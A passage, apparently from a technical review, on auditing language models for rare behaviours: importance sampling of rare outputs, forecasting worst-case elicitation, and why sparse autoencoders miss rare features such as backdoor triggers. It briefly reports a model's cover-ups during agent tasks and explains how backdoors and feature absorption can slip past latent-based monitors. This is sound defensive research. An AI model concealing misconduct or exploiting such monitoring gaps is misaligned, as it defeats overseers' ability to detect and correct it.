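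Features involved in misconduct may activate only when the input includes a realistic task as well as the right words. Mythos Preview's cover-ups, for example, happened during agent tasks. An auditor can build tasks in which breaking a rule would help, such as one the model can complete only by reading a forbidden file. The closer the task is to real use, the less likely the model is to recognise it as a test.

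An automated auditing agent is a language model that writes a prompt, reads the answer and adjusts the next prompt to pursue anything odd. It can find behaviour that its designers didn't list, but its results depend on the model used. Jones and colleagues tested whether they could forecast which of two models would be the better choice for writing prompts without this feedback on a given budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better prompts, but Claude 3.5 Haiku could write 10 to 100 times as many for the same money. Their forecasts, based on a small trial of each model, were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the better choice. When the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

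### Recovering the natural rate

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the enriched sample. Each input gets the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), so inputs that the auditor over-represented count for less. The natural firing rate is

Σ P(x) · 1[feature active on x] = Σ Q(x) · w(x) · 1[feature active on x]

where 1[…] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The right-hand side is the average of w · 1[feature active] over inputs drawn from Q, which the auditor can estimate from the enriched sample. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and they call Q the proposal distribution.

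Suppose that 0.1% of real conversations concern chemistry, and an auditor collects 5,000 of those and 5,000 others. A chemistry conversation has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and any other has weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the feature is active in 500 chemistry conversations and no others, its raw rate is 5%, but the corrected rate is

500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001

or one conversation in 10,000. Now suppose that it is also active in a single conversation about something else. That one case adds 1.998/10,000, or about 0.0002, and triples the estimate. It counts for twice as much as the 500 chemistry conversations together.

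Stronger enrichment makes this worse. Suppose the auditor collects 9,900 chemistry conversations and only 100 others, which now have a weight of 99.9 each. If the feature is active in one in 10,000 of the others, its natural rate is about 0.0002. The estimate is still correct on average over many samples, but 99% of samples will contain no firing outside chemistry and will give an estimate of about 0.0001, half the true rate. Nearly all the rest will contain one such firing, which raises the estimate to about 0.01, fifty times the true rate.

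A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each firing. It is only about 2 for the 501 firings in the first example, because one firing dominates the total weight. The 500 chemistry firings alone have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 500 even if the sample has missed an important firing elsewhere, because the check can detect only large weights that are already in the sample.

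The auditor also has to know P and Q. The auditor can get the share of chemistry conversations from usage records, but nobody knows how likely a real user is to type a particular synthetic prompt. An auditing agent changes its prompts as it goes, so its transcripts have no fixed Q unless the auditor records the probability of every choice. Such searches provide examples of a feature but don't show how often it fires in ordinary use. SPADE avoids this problem by returning to the full dataset. *Meeting the Challenges of High-Dimensional Single-Cell Data Analysis in Immunology* explains that the algorithm finally assigns every original cell to a cluster. An auditor can likewise find a feature in enriched text and then count its firings in ordinary text, if the feature is common enough to appear there.

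### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether one can estimate an event's rate without seeing the event in an ordinary sample. The event was the model ranking a chosen token as the most likely to come next. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish words. They measured the true rates on about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and kind of text, and chose tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 model runs.

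Two of the methods use importance sampling. One calculates which input tokens raise the target's score and samples those more often, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a higher score.

Their other two methods don't search for a triggering input. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then extrapolates. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the final activation for each sampled input into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

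Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ against the true probability p with the loss p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
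| Random-walk importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the best result for four layers is rough. Its loss of 1.48 is what a method would get if all its estimates were about 4 times too low, or all about 11 times too high. The scores are also better than an auditor could expect, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

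Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without that adjustment. Both importance-sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition gave estimates that were too high. Their own method moves through the space of activations in stages. If s measures how close an activation is to producing the target, and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are rising thresholds, then

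P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

If each stage keeps a tenth of the activations, eight stages reach an event with probability 10⁻⁸. After each stage, the algorithm copies the activations it kept and moves the copies at random, while keeping them above the current threshold and plausible under a distribution fitted to real activations. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. Its estimates were sometimes far too low, mainly because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when the loss penalized underestimates heavily, so a cautious auditor might prefer it.

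A latent fires when its encoder value exceeds zero, so its firing is also an event defined by a single activation. The same methods could therefore estimate how often a latent fires, even if it never fired on the sampled inputs. This is an inference that neither paper tested.

Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random choice of tokens leads to a rare answer. Both P and Q are known in this case, because language models assign a probability to every answer they generate. Angell and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations on unsafe and safe examples and added it to the residual stream, which made harmful answers more common. They reweighted these answers to estimate how often the original model would give them. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough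 for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They checked against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm the much smaller probabilities they also report, some below one in a billion.

Long answers make the weights unstable, because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. If the original model gives each of 500 tokens a probability 5% higher than the altered model does, the weight is 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about 40 billion. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to produce the event more often and penalise it for drifting from the original. They adjust the penalty according to the effective sample size. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, with independent reference values for more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as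 10⁻⁹. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included, at estimating how often particular tokens appear when their probabilities are between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for a typical event rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using a second one. They use the original model's internal activations to decide which unfinished answers get more of the sampling budget.

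### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An auditor who tests a thousand prompts may want to know about the worst of the next hundred thousand. Jones and colleagues estimate this from each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour in question. They convert p into a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls in a straight line:

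log(share of prompts above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method is to fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Along that line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third at each step, so the forecast is about 10^−2.7 (0.2%) for the top 0.01% and 10^−1.8 (1.7%) for the top 0.001%.

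The method was fairly accurate for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set. For questions about dangerous substances, its forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because estimating the chance of any useful answer takes many samples. The better sampling methods of 2026 reduce the number needed. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 7,725 rewritten requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the rest, with good agreement.

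In both studies, the test prompts came from the same distribution as the prompts to be forecast. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and ten high scores provide no information about a separate group of prompts missing from the test set.

### When the proposal never produces the trigger

Importance sampling is correct on average only if Q(x) is above zero wherever the feature is active and P(x) is above zero. If the enriched sample can never contain the trigger, the estimate omits the trigger's contribution, however many inputs the auditor draws. Mixing in some random strings technically meets the condition, but they would almost certainly never include a trigger such as a long random password. The estimate would then be zero, and the auditor would see no large weight to suggest a problem.

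Wu and Hilton hope that methods that don't search for inputs can eventually help in such cases. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. But for a backdoor, extrapolation works only if activations on ordinary text carry some trace of the response to the password, and an auditor who has never seen the password cannot check whether they do.

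## Training a dictionary that keeps rare features

Collecting many examples of a feature doesn't help if the SAE never learns a latent for it. SAEs tend to learn common features and leave out rare ones, because training minimises the average loss over tokens. Researchers have tried to correct this by reviving unused latents, nesting small dictionaries inside large ones, training on selected text and giving rare features larger updates.

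### What an average rewards

Suppose a feature fires on a fraction p of tokens, always with strength a, along a direction of length one. Without a latent for it, every firing adds a² to the reconstruction error. With a latent that captures it, every firing costs only the sparsity penalty λa. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by about

p(a² − λa)

A feature that fires on one token in 100 contributes 10,000 times as much to this average as an equally strong feature that fires on one token in a million. If the penalty is small, the rare feature would have to be about 100 times as strong to contribute as much. The formula doesn't depend on what a feature does, so a backdoor and an unusual surname count the same if they have the same frequency and strength.

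### How cell biologists lose rare types before clustering

Single-cell analysis can lose rare cell types in a similar way. Biologists usually keep only the genes that vary most before clustering cells (2,000 genes in the preparation for the rare-cell benchmark REACH). They then apply principal component analysis, which replaces the genes with a few dozen directions along which the cells differ most. Both steps measure variation across all cells, and a rare type adds little to it. The following examples illustrate the arithmetic, not how often real studies lose a type.

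A gene with level 3 in one cell in 1,000 and level 0 in the rest has a variance of 0.001 × 0.999 × 3², or about 0.009. A gene with level 1 in half the cells and level 0 in the rest has a variance of 0.25, so ranking by variance alone puts this second gene far ahead. Analysts often correct for a gene's average level, which can reverse the order. Dividing variance by mean gives about 3 for the rare cell type's gene and 0.5 for the common one.

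Keeping only the top principal components can still remove the rare cell type. Suppose random variation has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the rare cells, which make up 0.1% of the total, lie ten standard deviations from all others along a direction of their own. They add only 0.001 × 10² = 0.1 to the variance in that direction, for a total of 1.1. If the fiftieth component has a variance of 2, an analyst who keeps fifty components discards that direction. The rare cells were easy to distinguish in the full table, but they now lie among the others, and no clustering algorithm can recover them from the remaining components.

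Biologists can return to the full table, isolate one broad cluster and choose new genes and components within it. If the rare type makes up 5% of the immune cells, for example, it contributes about 4.75 to their variance instead of 0.1.

An SAE does not discard directions in this way, because it has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Anything it fails to reconstruct stays in the error, x − x̂, where an auditor can still look for it. But the number of latents is limited, and training assigns them by their effect on the same kind of average.

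### Dividing the latents among features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing up a budget. The SAE has N latents, and nᵢ of them go to feature i, which occurs on a fraction pᵢ of tokens. If Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when feature i occurs, the best dictionary minimises

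Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

This sum is exact only if each latent responds to a single feature and the features' directions are at right angles. Real features overlap, so the model is a simplification.

In the simplest case, a feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength. When it is present, one latent reduces its loss from 1 to the sparsity penalty λ, and a second latent doesn't reduce it further. If feature i is present with probability pᵢ, its first latent therefore reduces the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so an SAE with N latents does best by giving one to each of the N most common features.

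The size of dictionary that a rare feature needs then depends on how steeply frequencies fall. Michaud and colleagues rank the features from commonest to rarest and assume that

pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

If α is 0.5, a feature ten times rarer than another is about 4.6 times (10^(1/1.5)) further down the ranking, so the dictionary needs about 4.6 times as many latents to reach it. For a feature a thousand times rarer, it needs 100 times as many.

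The evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet is less favourable. Templeton and colleagues began to find latents for most concepts at a frequency of roughly one divided by the number of working latents, so a concept ten times rarer needs ten times as many working latents. This corresponds to an α near zero, which is Zipf's law, and they suggest this law as a possible explanation.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether a concept had a latent by giving Claude a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The paper estimated how often each concept appeared by searching for the word itself, which overcounts an element like lead because the word has other meanings. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Claude's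 own, so a concept may have lacked a latent because the SAE rarely saw it or because Claude had learned little about it.

A dictionary that lacks a latent for a concept may still capture it through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An arbitrary password is less likely to be identifiable from a combination of existing latents.

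Capturing rare concepts only by enlarging the dictionary would take a lot of compute. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a billion working latents, 83 times as many as the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had. Training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of tokens, so it would rise about 7,000-fold if the training data had to grow as fast as the dictionary.

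Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found a slower increase when they trained SAEs on GPT-4. The number of tokens needed grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, which would increase training compute about 1,500-fold. They expect this trend to break down eventually, because each latent would receive a training signal from fewer and fewer tokens.

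### When common features take many latents

Some features vary continuously instead of being on or off. For example, a group of latents in the small language model GPT-2 traces a circle as the model reads the names of weekdays. Researchers call such features manifolds. Manifolds can use up many latents.

Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent covered a shorter arc and was active less often, so the total loss kept falling slightly. An SAE might therefore lower its loss more by adding latents to a common manifold than by learning a new rare feature.

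To find the best division, they assume that every feature's loss falls as L(n) = n^−β. At the optimum, one more latent must save the same amount wherever it goes, so βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β) is equal for all features that have latents. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is greater than α, the number of features with latents grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is less than α, a few common features take up a fixed share of the latents no matter how large the dictionary is, and the number of features covered grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most common feature takes up about a third of all latents, and the ten most common together take up about 70%. A dictionary 100 times as large would then cover only about 25 times as many features.

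One manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most common feature was continuous and α was 0.5. An SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. We can check that figure by comparing how much one more latent would reduce the loss in each case. If the most common feature has a frequency of 1 and already has n latents, giving it another reduces the loss by βn^−(1+β), while a latent for the k-th most common feature reduces it by k^−1.5. With β = 0.05, the two reductions are equal at k = 3 million when n is about 100 million.

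Michaud and colleagues doubt that real SAEs behave this way. They got a β of about 0.05 from hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same strength. When they let the strength vary, as it does in real models, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, because the SAE had learned a set of basic directions and more latents didn't help. They consider this the strongest argument against the problem.

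They also looked for signs of crowding in Gemma Scope, a collection of open SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models. If thousands of latents covered one manifold, many would have nearly identical directions. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In the one SAE they examined further, those neighbours never activated across a sample of more than 250 million tokens.

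The value of α remains unknown. Michaud and colleagues ranked Gemma Scope latents by firing rate and found that the rates fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in another. They infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula sets the exponent to −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, and β could not be smaller than α. Latents don't match features one to one, so the slopes don't settle the question.

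### Dark matter

Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (ed. Adam Jermyn, 2024) that even an SAE that used its latents well might leave most features undiscovered. The team's largest dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumes at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the 13 million the dictionary had resolved. A model may also have many features that each store a single memorised passage.

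Olah calls these rare features dark matter, after the matter that astronomers infer but cannot see. He suggests that features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find unless dictionary learning becomes orders of magnitude more efficient. He adds that they matter less because they are uncommon. That is reasonable for understanding a model's ordinary behaviour, but not for finding a backdoor, which an attacker can trigger at will.

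Knowing about a coffee shop doesn't prove that Claude has a separate feature for it, since Claude could combine more general features. But Gao and colleagues found direct evidence that SAEs leave out useful information. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

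"Dark matter" can also refer to the error vector, the part of an activation that the SAE leaves unexplained, whatever its cause. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. An auditor could therefore predict fairly well how large an SAE's error will be on a given token, but a large error does not identify the missing feature.

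### Holes in general latents

When an SAE learns a latent for a rare feature, a more general latent can become less reliable. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It can happen when one feature always implies another, as the word "short" implies the first letter S. An SAE could activate one latent for the word and another for its first letter, but it can reduce the sparsity penalty by including the letter's direction in the latent for "short" and leaving the letter latent off.

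Suppose the two features have perpendicular unit directions and both occur with strength 1. Separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points along their sum reconstructs them equally well with a penalty of √2λ, or about 1.41λ. The SAE therefore reduces its penalty by about 0.59λ each time it absorbs the general feature.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four artificial features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, present in 5% of the data, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, and so missed a fifth of its cases.

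The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it didn't activate on "short", and a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent pointed only slightly in the direction for the letter S, but it activated about five times as strongly as the letter latent normally did. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the letter's direction from the latent, switching it off had little effect.

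Chanin and colleagues measured absorption by looking for words where a linear probe identified the first letter correctly but the SAE's latents for that letter did not activate. They counted a case only if a single other latent pointed partly in the letter's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent activates only weakly. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to these cases.

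Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. A larger dictionary may therefore cover more rare features while its general latents miss more of the cases they should detect. If an auditor monitors a general latent for concealment, and the SAE also has a latent for the concealment that a backdoor causes, the general latent may not activate in the backdoor cases. Chanin and colleagues studied first letters, so whether absorption also affects latents for dangerous behaviour remains to be tested.

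Larger dictionaries also use latents to represent combinations of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two of which are active at a time. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each colour-shape pair, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time.

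Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones to see which contained new information. Some reduced the smaller SAE's error, so they represented something it had missed, while others increased the error because they duplicated what was already there. Templeton and colleagues saw both effects in Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became eleven in the largest, and nearby latents for earthquakes had no counterpart in the smallest. A larger dictionary therefore covers fewer new features than the number of latents it adds.

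### Reviving dead latents

The simplest remedy is to revive dead latents, which are those that never fire. A dead latent receives no training signal through its encoder, so training cannot move it towards a more useful direction. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes three methods of reviving dead latents. Resampling periodically resets them and points them towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Ghost gradients give them a training signal by computing what they would have contributed if they had fired. AuxK adds a second reconstruction task.

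Gao and colleagues developed AuxK. During training, they mark a latent as dead if it has not fired for about 10 million tokens. For each activation, they calculate the main SAE's error, e = x − x̂, and then use the 512 dead latents that respond most to produce an estimate ê of that error. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

They also start each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction, so that the latent initially detects what it writes. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. With both measures, only 7% were dead in the SAE with 16 million latents that they trained on 40 billion tokens. This left about 15 million working latents, more than the 12 million in Templeton and colleagues' dictionary of 34 million. AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation, although its loss occasionally becomes undefined in large runs and has to be set to zero.

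More working latents should help with features just below the dictionary's current limit. But Gao and colleagues checked for expected features with 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, which provide little evidence about features that occur once in a million tokens. AuxK could even harm very rare features. A latent that fires on one token in 100 million would usually go 10 million tokens without firing, so AuxK would treat it as dead and train it on whatever the SAE currently reconstructs badly. Waiting longer before treating latents as dead would reduce this risk, but leave useless latents idle for longer.

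### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has several dictionaries inside one another. As Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, training requires the first m₁ latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

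Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

Nesting discourages absorption. If the smallest dictionary contains the latent for words that start with S but not the latent for "short", the S latent has to fire on "short" for that dictionary to represent the initial S. Martin-Linares and Ling report that nested SAEs had much less absorption than other designs in the SAEBench tests on Gemma-2-2B, and still reconstructed activations competitively. The extra reconstructions make training take more compute, and separate training runs may still learn different latents.

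Nesting mainly protects general latents. The first latents contribute to every term of the loss and the last ones only to the final term, so training puts more emphasis on common features. An auditor who monitors broad concepts such as deception would probably benefit, but one looking for an unknown trigger may not.

Martin-Linares and Ling's own method also favours common features. They train a nested SAE, keep the latents that contribute most to predicting the next token, and use them to start the next round. Each latent's score is the 99th percentile of its contribution across sampled tokens. A latent that fires on fewer than 1% of those tokens scores zero, because it contributes nothing on the rest. After seven rounds, 197 of about 65,000 latents formed a stable core. This core cannot contain such rare features, though it may be a good basis for comparing SAEs.

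### Fitting a second SAE to the error

Another option is to train one SAE, freeze it and train a second on its errors. The final reconstruction is the sum of their outputs. Because the first SAE already explains most of the common features, the second could have more capacity for rare ones. AuxK does something similar within a single training run, and Leask and colleagues found that latents from a larger SAE can explain part of a smaller one's error. Neither shows that a separate second SAE would find rare features.

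Errors on common features would probably still outweigh missing rare features in the second SAE's loss. Suppose a feature of strength 1 fires on one token in 100, and the first SAE's estimate of its strength is off by 10% each time. This leaves an average squared error of 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴. A feature of the same strength that fires on one token in a million and has no latent leaves only 10⁻⁶. Correcting the common feature would therefore reduce the second SAE's loss by 100 times as much as learning the rare one.

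A higher sparsity penalty λ in the second SAE might help. With the loss used for Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent for a single isolated direction stays off unless the input's strength along that direction exceeds λ/2. A suitable λ could therefore filter out the small leftovers of common features while still detecting a rare feature that is present at full strength. The method also requires running the first SAE on every activation, so total compute depends on the size of both SAEs.

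### Specialized SAEs

One can also train on text that contains fewer common features instead of correcting for them. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) do this in *Decoding Dark Matter* with what they call Specialized SAEs. They start with a small set of examples from a chosen field, retrieve similar text from a large corpus and continue training an existing SAE on it. Biologists do something similar when they isolate a broad cluster of cells before choosing genes again.

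The physics experiment started with about 9,200 tokens from scientific papers and used them to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from a general web corpus. An SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2B was then trained on the retrieved text for another 1,000 steps. Searching by meaning with an embedding model gave better results than keyword search, especially on physics questions in a different format from the papers. Ranking the retrieved texts by their effect on training improved the results only slightly. Repeated training on the original examples made the SAE better on similar papers but worse on the questions.

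At the same number of active latents, the specialized SAE preserved more of the model's ability to predict physics text than an SAE trained further on general text. Muhamed and colleagues also looked at which words each latent makes the model more likely to produce, and found that the specialized latents covered more of the rare physics words. This test does not measure whether a latent fires every time a rare concept appears. Each experiment took less than 12 hours on four graphics cards.

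A second test used short professional biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied on gender. They then switched off latents associated with gender and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The SAEs had 32,768 latents, and five biographies were enough to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text. The table gives the accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst, which was 24.4% before any correction and 91.9% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

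| SAE and treatment | General SAE | Specialized SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary, gender latents off | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full dictionary, classifier then retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One eighth of the dictionary, gender latents off | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One eighth of the dictionary, classifier then retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

Specialization helped most when the general dictionary was small. With the full dictionary, retraining the classifier removed nearly all of specialization's advantage. Muhamed and colleagues also used balanced data, which an auditor may not have, to choose which latents to switch off. Gender is common in biographies, so this experiment tests how well an SAE separates concepts in one field and provides little evidence about its ability to find rare ones.

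The main limitation is that an auditor has to specify the field. An auditor could use a few examples of deceptive answers to search for similar ones, but nobody can provide examples of a backdoor whose trigger and effect are unknown.

### Giving more weight to large errors

Common concepts dominate even within a specialized collection, so Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. Instead of the average, they minimise the tilted risk

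(1/t) · log E[exp(t · L)]

where L is the usual SAE loss on one token, E is the average over a batch and t is the tilt. When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In each training step, the weight of token i is

exp(tLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tLⱼ)

Suppose that 99 tokens in a batch have a loss of 1, and one token with an unlearned feature has a loss of 2. Ordinary training gives that token 1% of the weight, while training with t = 5 gives it 60%.

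Tilting can do this only in batches that include the feature. Muhamed and colleagues used 4,096 tokens per batch for physics, and a feature that fires on one token in a million would appear in about 0.4% of such batches. Even if the feature received all the weight in those batches, its average share would rise from one in a million to about one in 244. That is a large improvement, but this limit is why tilting and retrieval work better together.

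The same formula amplifies noise. A token from garbled text, or one with an unusually large activation, may also have a high loss and receive the same extra weight. With t = 5, ten such tokens with a loss of 2.5 would reduce the weight of the rare feature's token from 60% to less than 1%. The first tokens of a text could cause this problem in practice. Gao and colleagues rescale all activations to the same length and believe a main effect is to reduce the influence of those tokens.

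Muhamed and colleagues tested an extreme tilt, t = 10⁹, on a tiny language model and an SAE with 64 latents. This tilt puts nearly all the weight on the token with the highest loss. The SAE reconstructed rare words better and its largest errors were smaller, but its average error was slightly higher. On physics text, tilting produced broader latents that covered more rare words. It was also easier to predict when these latents would fire from descriptions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Broad latents are useful for detecting a concept, but less useful for changing one specific behaviour. High tilts can also make training slower and numerically unstable.

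### Adjusting the updates for frequency

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeFOND, a method that changes how training updates each latent. In ordinary training, a latent's direction improves mainly when its feature is present, so a feature that occurs half as often is learned half as fast. BeFOND corrects for this with the Fisher information, which measures how much a change in a parameter alters the probabilities that a model assigns to its data. Changing a rare feature's direction alters these probabilities very little, so dividing by this sensitivity makes the update larger. For a rare feature, this is roughly the same as dividing by its firing rate.

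Vafaii and colleagues prove that, with the correction, rare and common features are learned at the same rate near the solution. But a rare feature's update still relies on few examples, so enlarging the update should also amplify the effect of any noise in those examples.

BeFOND also replaces the encoder. An ordinary SAE computes which latents are active in a single pass, and can activate the wrong latent when features have overlapping directions. BeFOND adjusts its estimates repeatedly, and when one latent accounts for part of an activation, overlapping latents become less active. This requires more computation for every token. But better inference alone is not enough. Vafaii and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with a repeated procedure, but still failed to recover the missing features.

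On artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, BeFOND learned more accurate dictionaries than ordinary SAEs and detected rare features with few misses or false positives. The benchmark's standard dataset has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Its rarest features have a base firing rate of one in 2,000 samples, which is 500 times the rate of a one-in-a-million feature.

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on activations from Gemma-2-2B. They tested it on sparse probing, in which a classifier uses a few latents to recognise a labelled concept. With about 524,000 latents, BeFOND needed only about 6 million training tokens to match Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 8 billion. Its results kept improving as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 latents, while those of the other SAEs largely levelled off. Olah hoped for this kind of efficiency gain, but a feature that fires on one token in a million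 would appear only about six times in 6 million tokens, and sparse probing does not test whether six examples are enough to learn it.

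## Applying rare-cell algorithms to model activations

Cell biologists have written many algorithms that search a table of cells for rare types nobody has named in advance. An auditor could run them on a table of activations, with or without an SAE. They would probably work poorly on raw activations, because most rely on distances between cells, and a rare feature hardly changes the distance between two tokens. They may work better on the SAE's reconstruction error or on its rarest latents.

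### Algorithms that start from clusters

Ordinary clustering usually misses very rare cell types. Wegmann, Neri and colleagues (2019), in *CellSIUS provides sensitive and specific detection of rare cell populations*, sequenced eight human cell lines, so they knew each cell's true type. They tested seven clustering methods on a subset of 3,989 cells in which the two rarest types had only three and six cells. None of the methods identified these two types correctly, and most merged the rare cells into larger clusters. The same methods generally did well on types that made up more than 2% of cells.

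*GiniClust* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) changed which genes the clustering uses, choosing those with a high Gini index, economists' measure of income inequality. The index is 0 if every cell expresses the gene equally and close to 1 if a few cells account for nearly all of its expression. For a gene that is equally active in a fraction f of cells and off in the rest, it is 1 − f, or 0.999 for a gene active in one cell in 1,000. In a simulation of a million cells, the Gini index could distinguish a rare type's gene from an ordinary one even when the type made up less than 0.01% of cells, but variance divided by mean could not. GiniClust then groups cells in dense regions and leaves out isolated ones. Among 2,509 mouse embryonic stem cells, it found a group of three cells that expressed genes typical of a two-cell embryo.

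RaceID, an older algorithm, first sorts cells into large clusters. It then fits a statistical model of how much each gene varies by chance and flags cells whose expression is too improbable for their cluster. RaceID is slow, taking about 79 hours to process 5,000 cells in one test.

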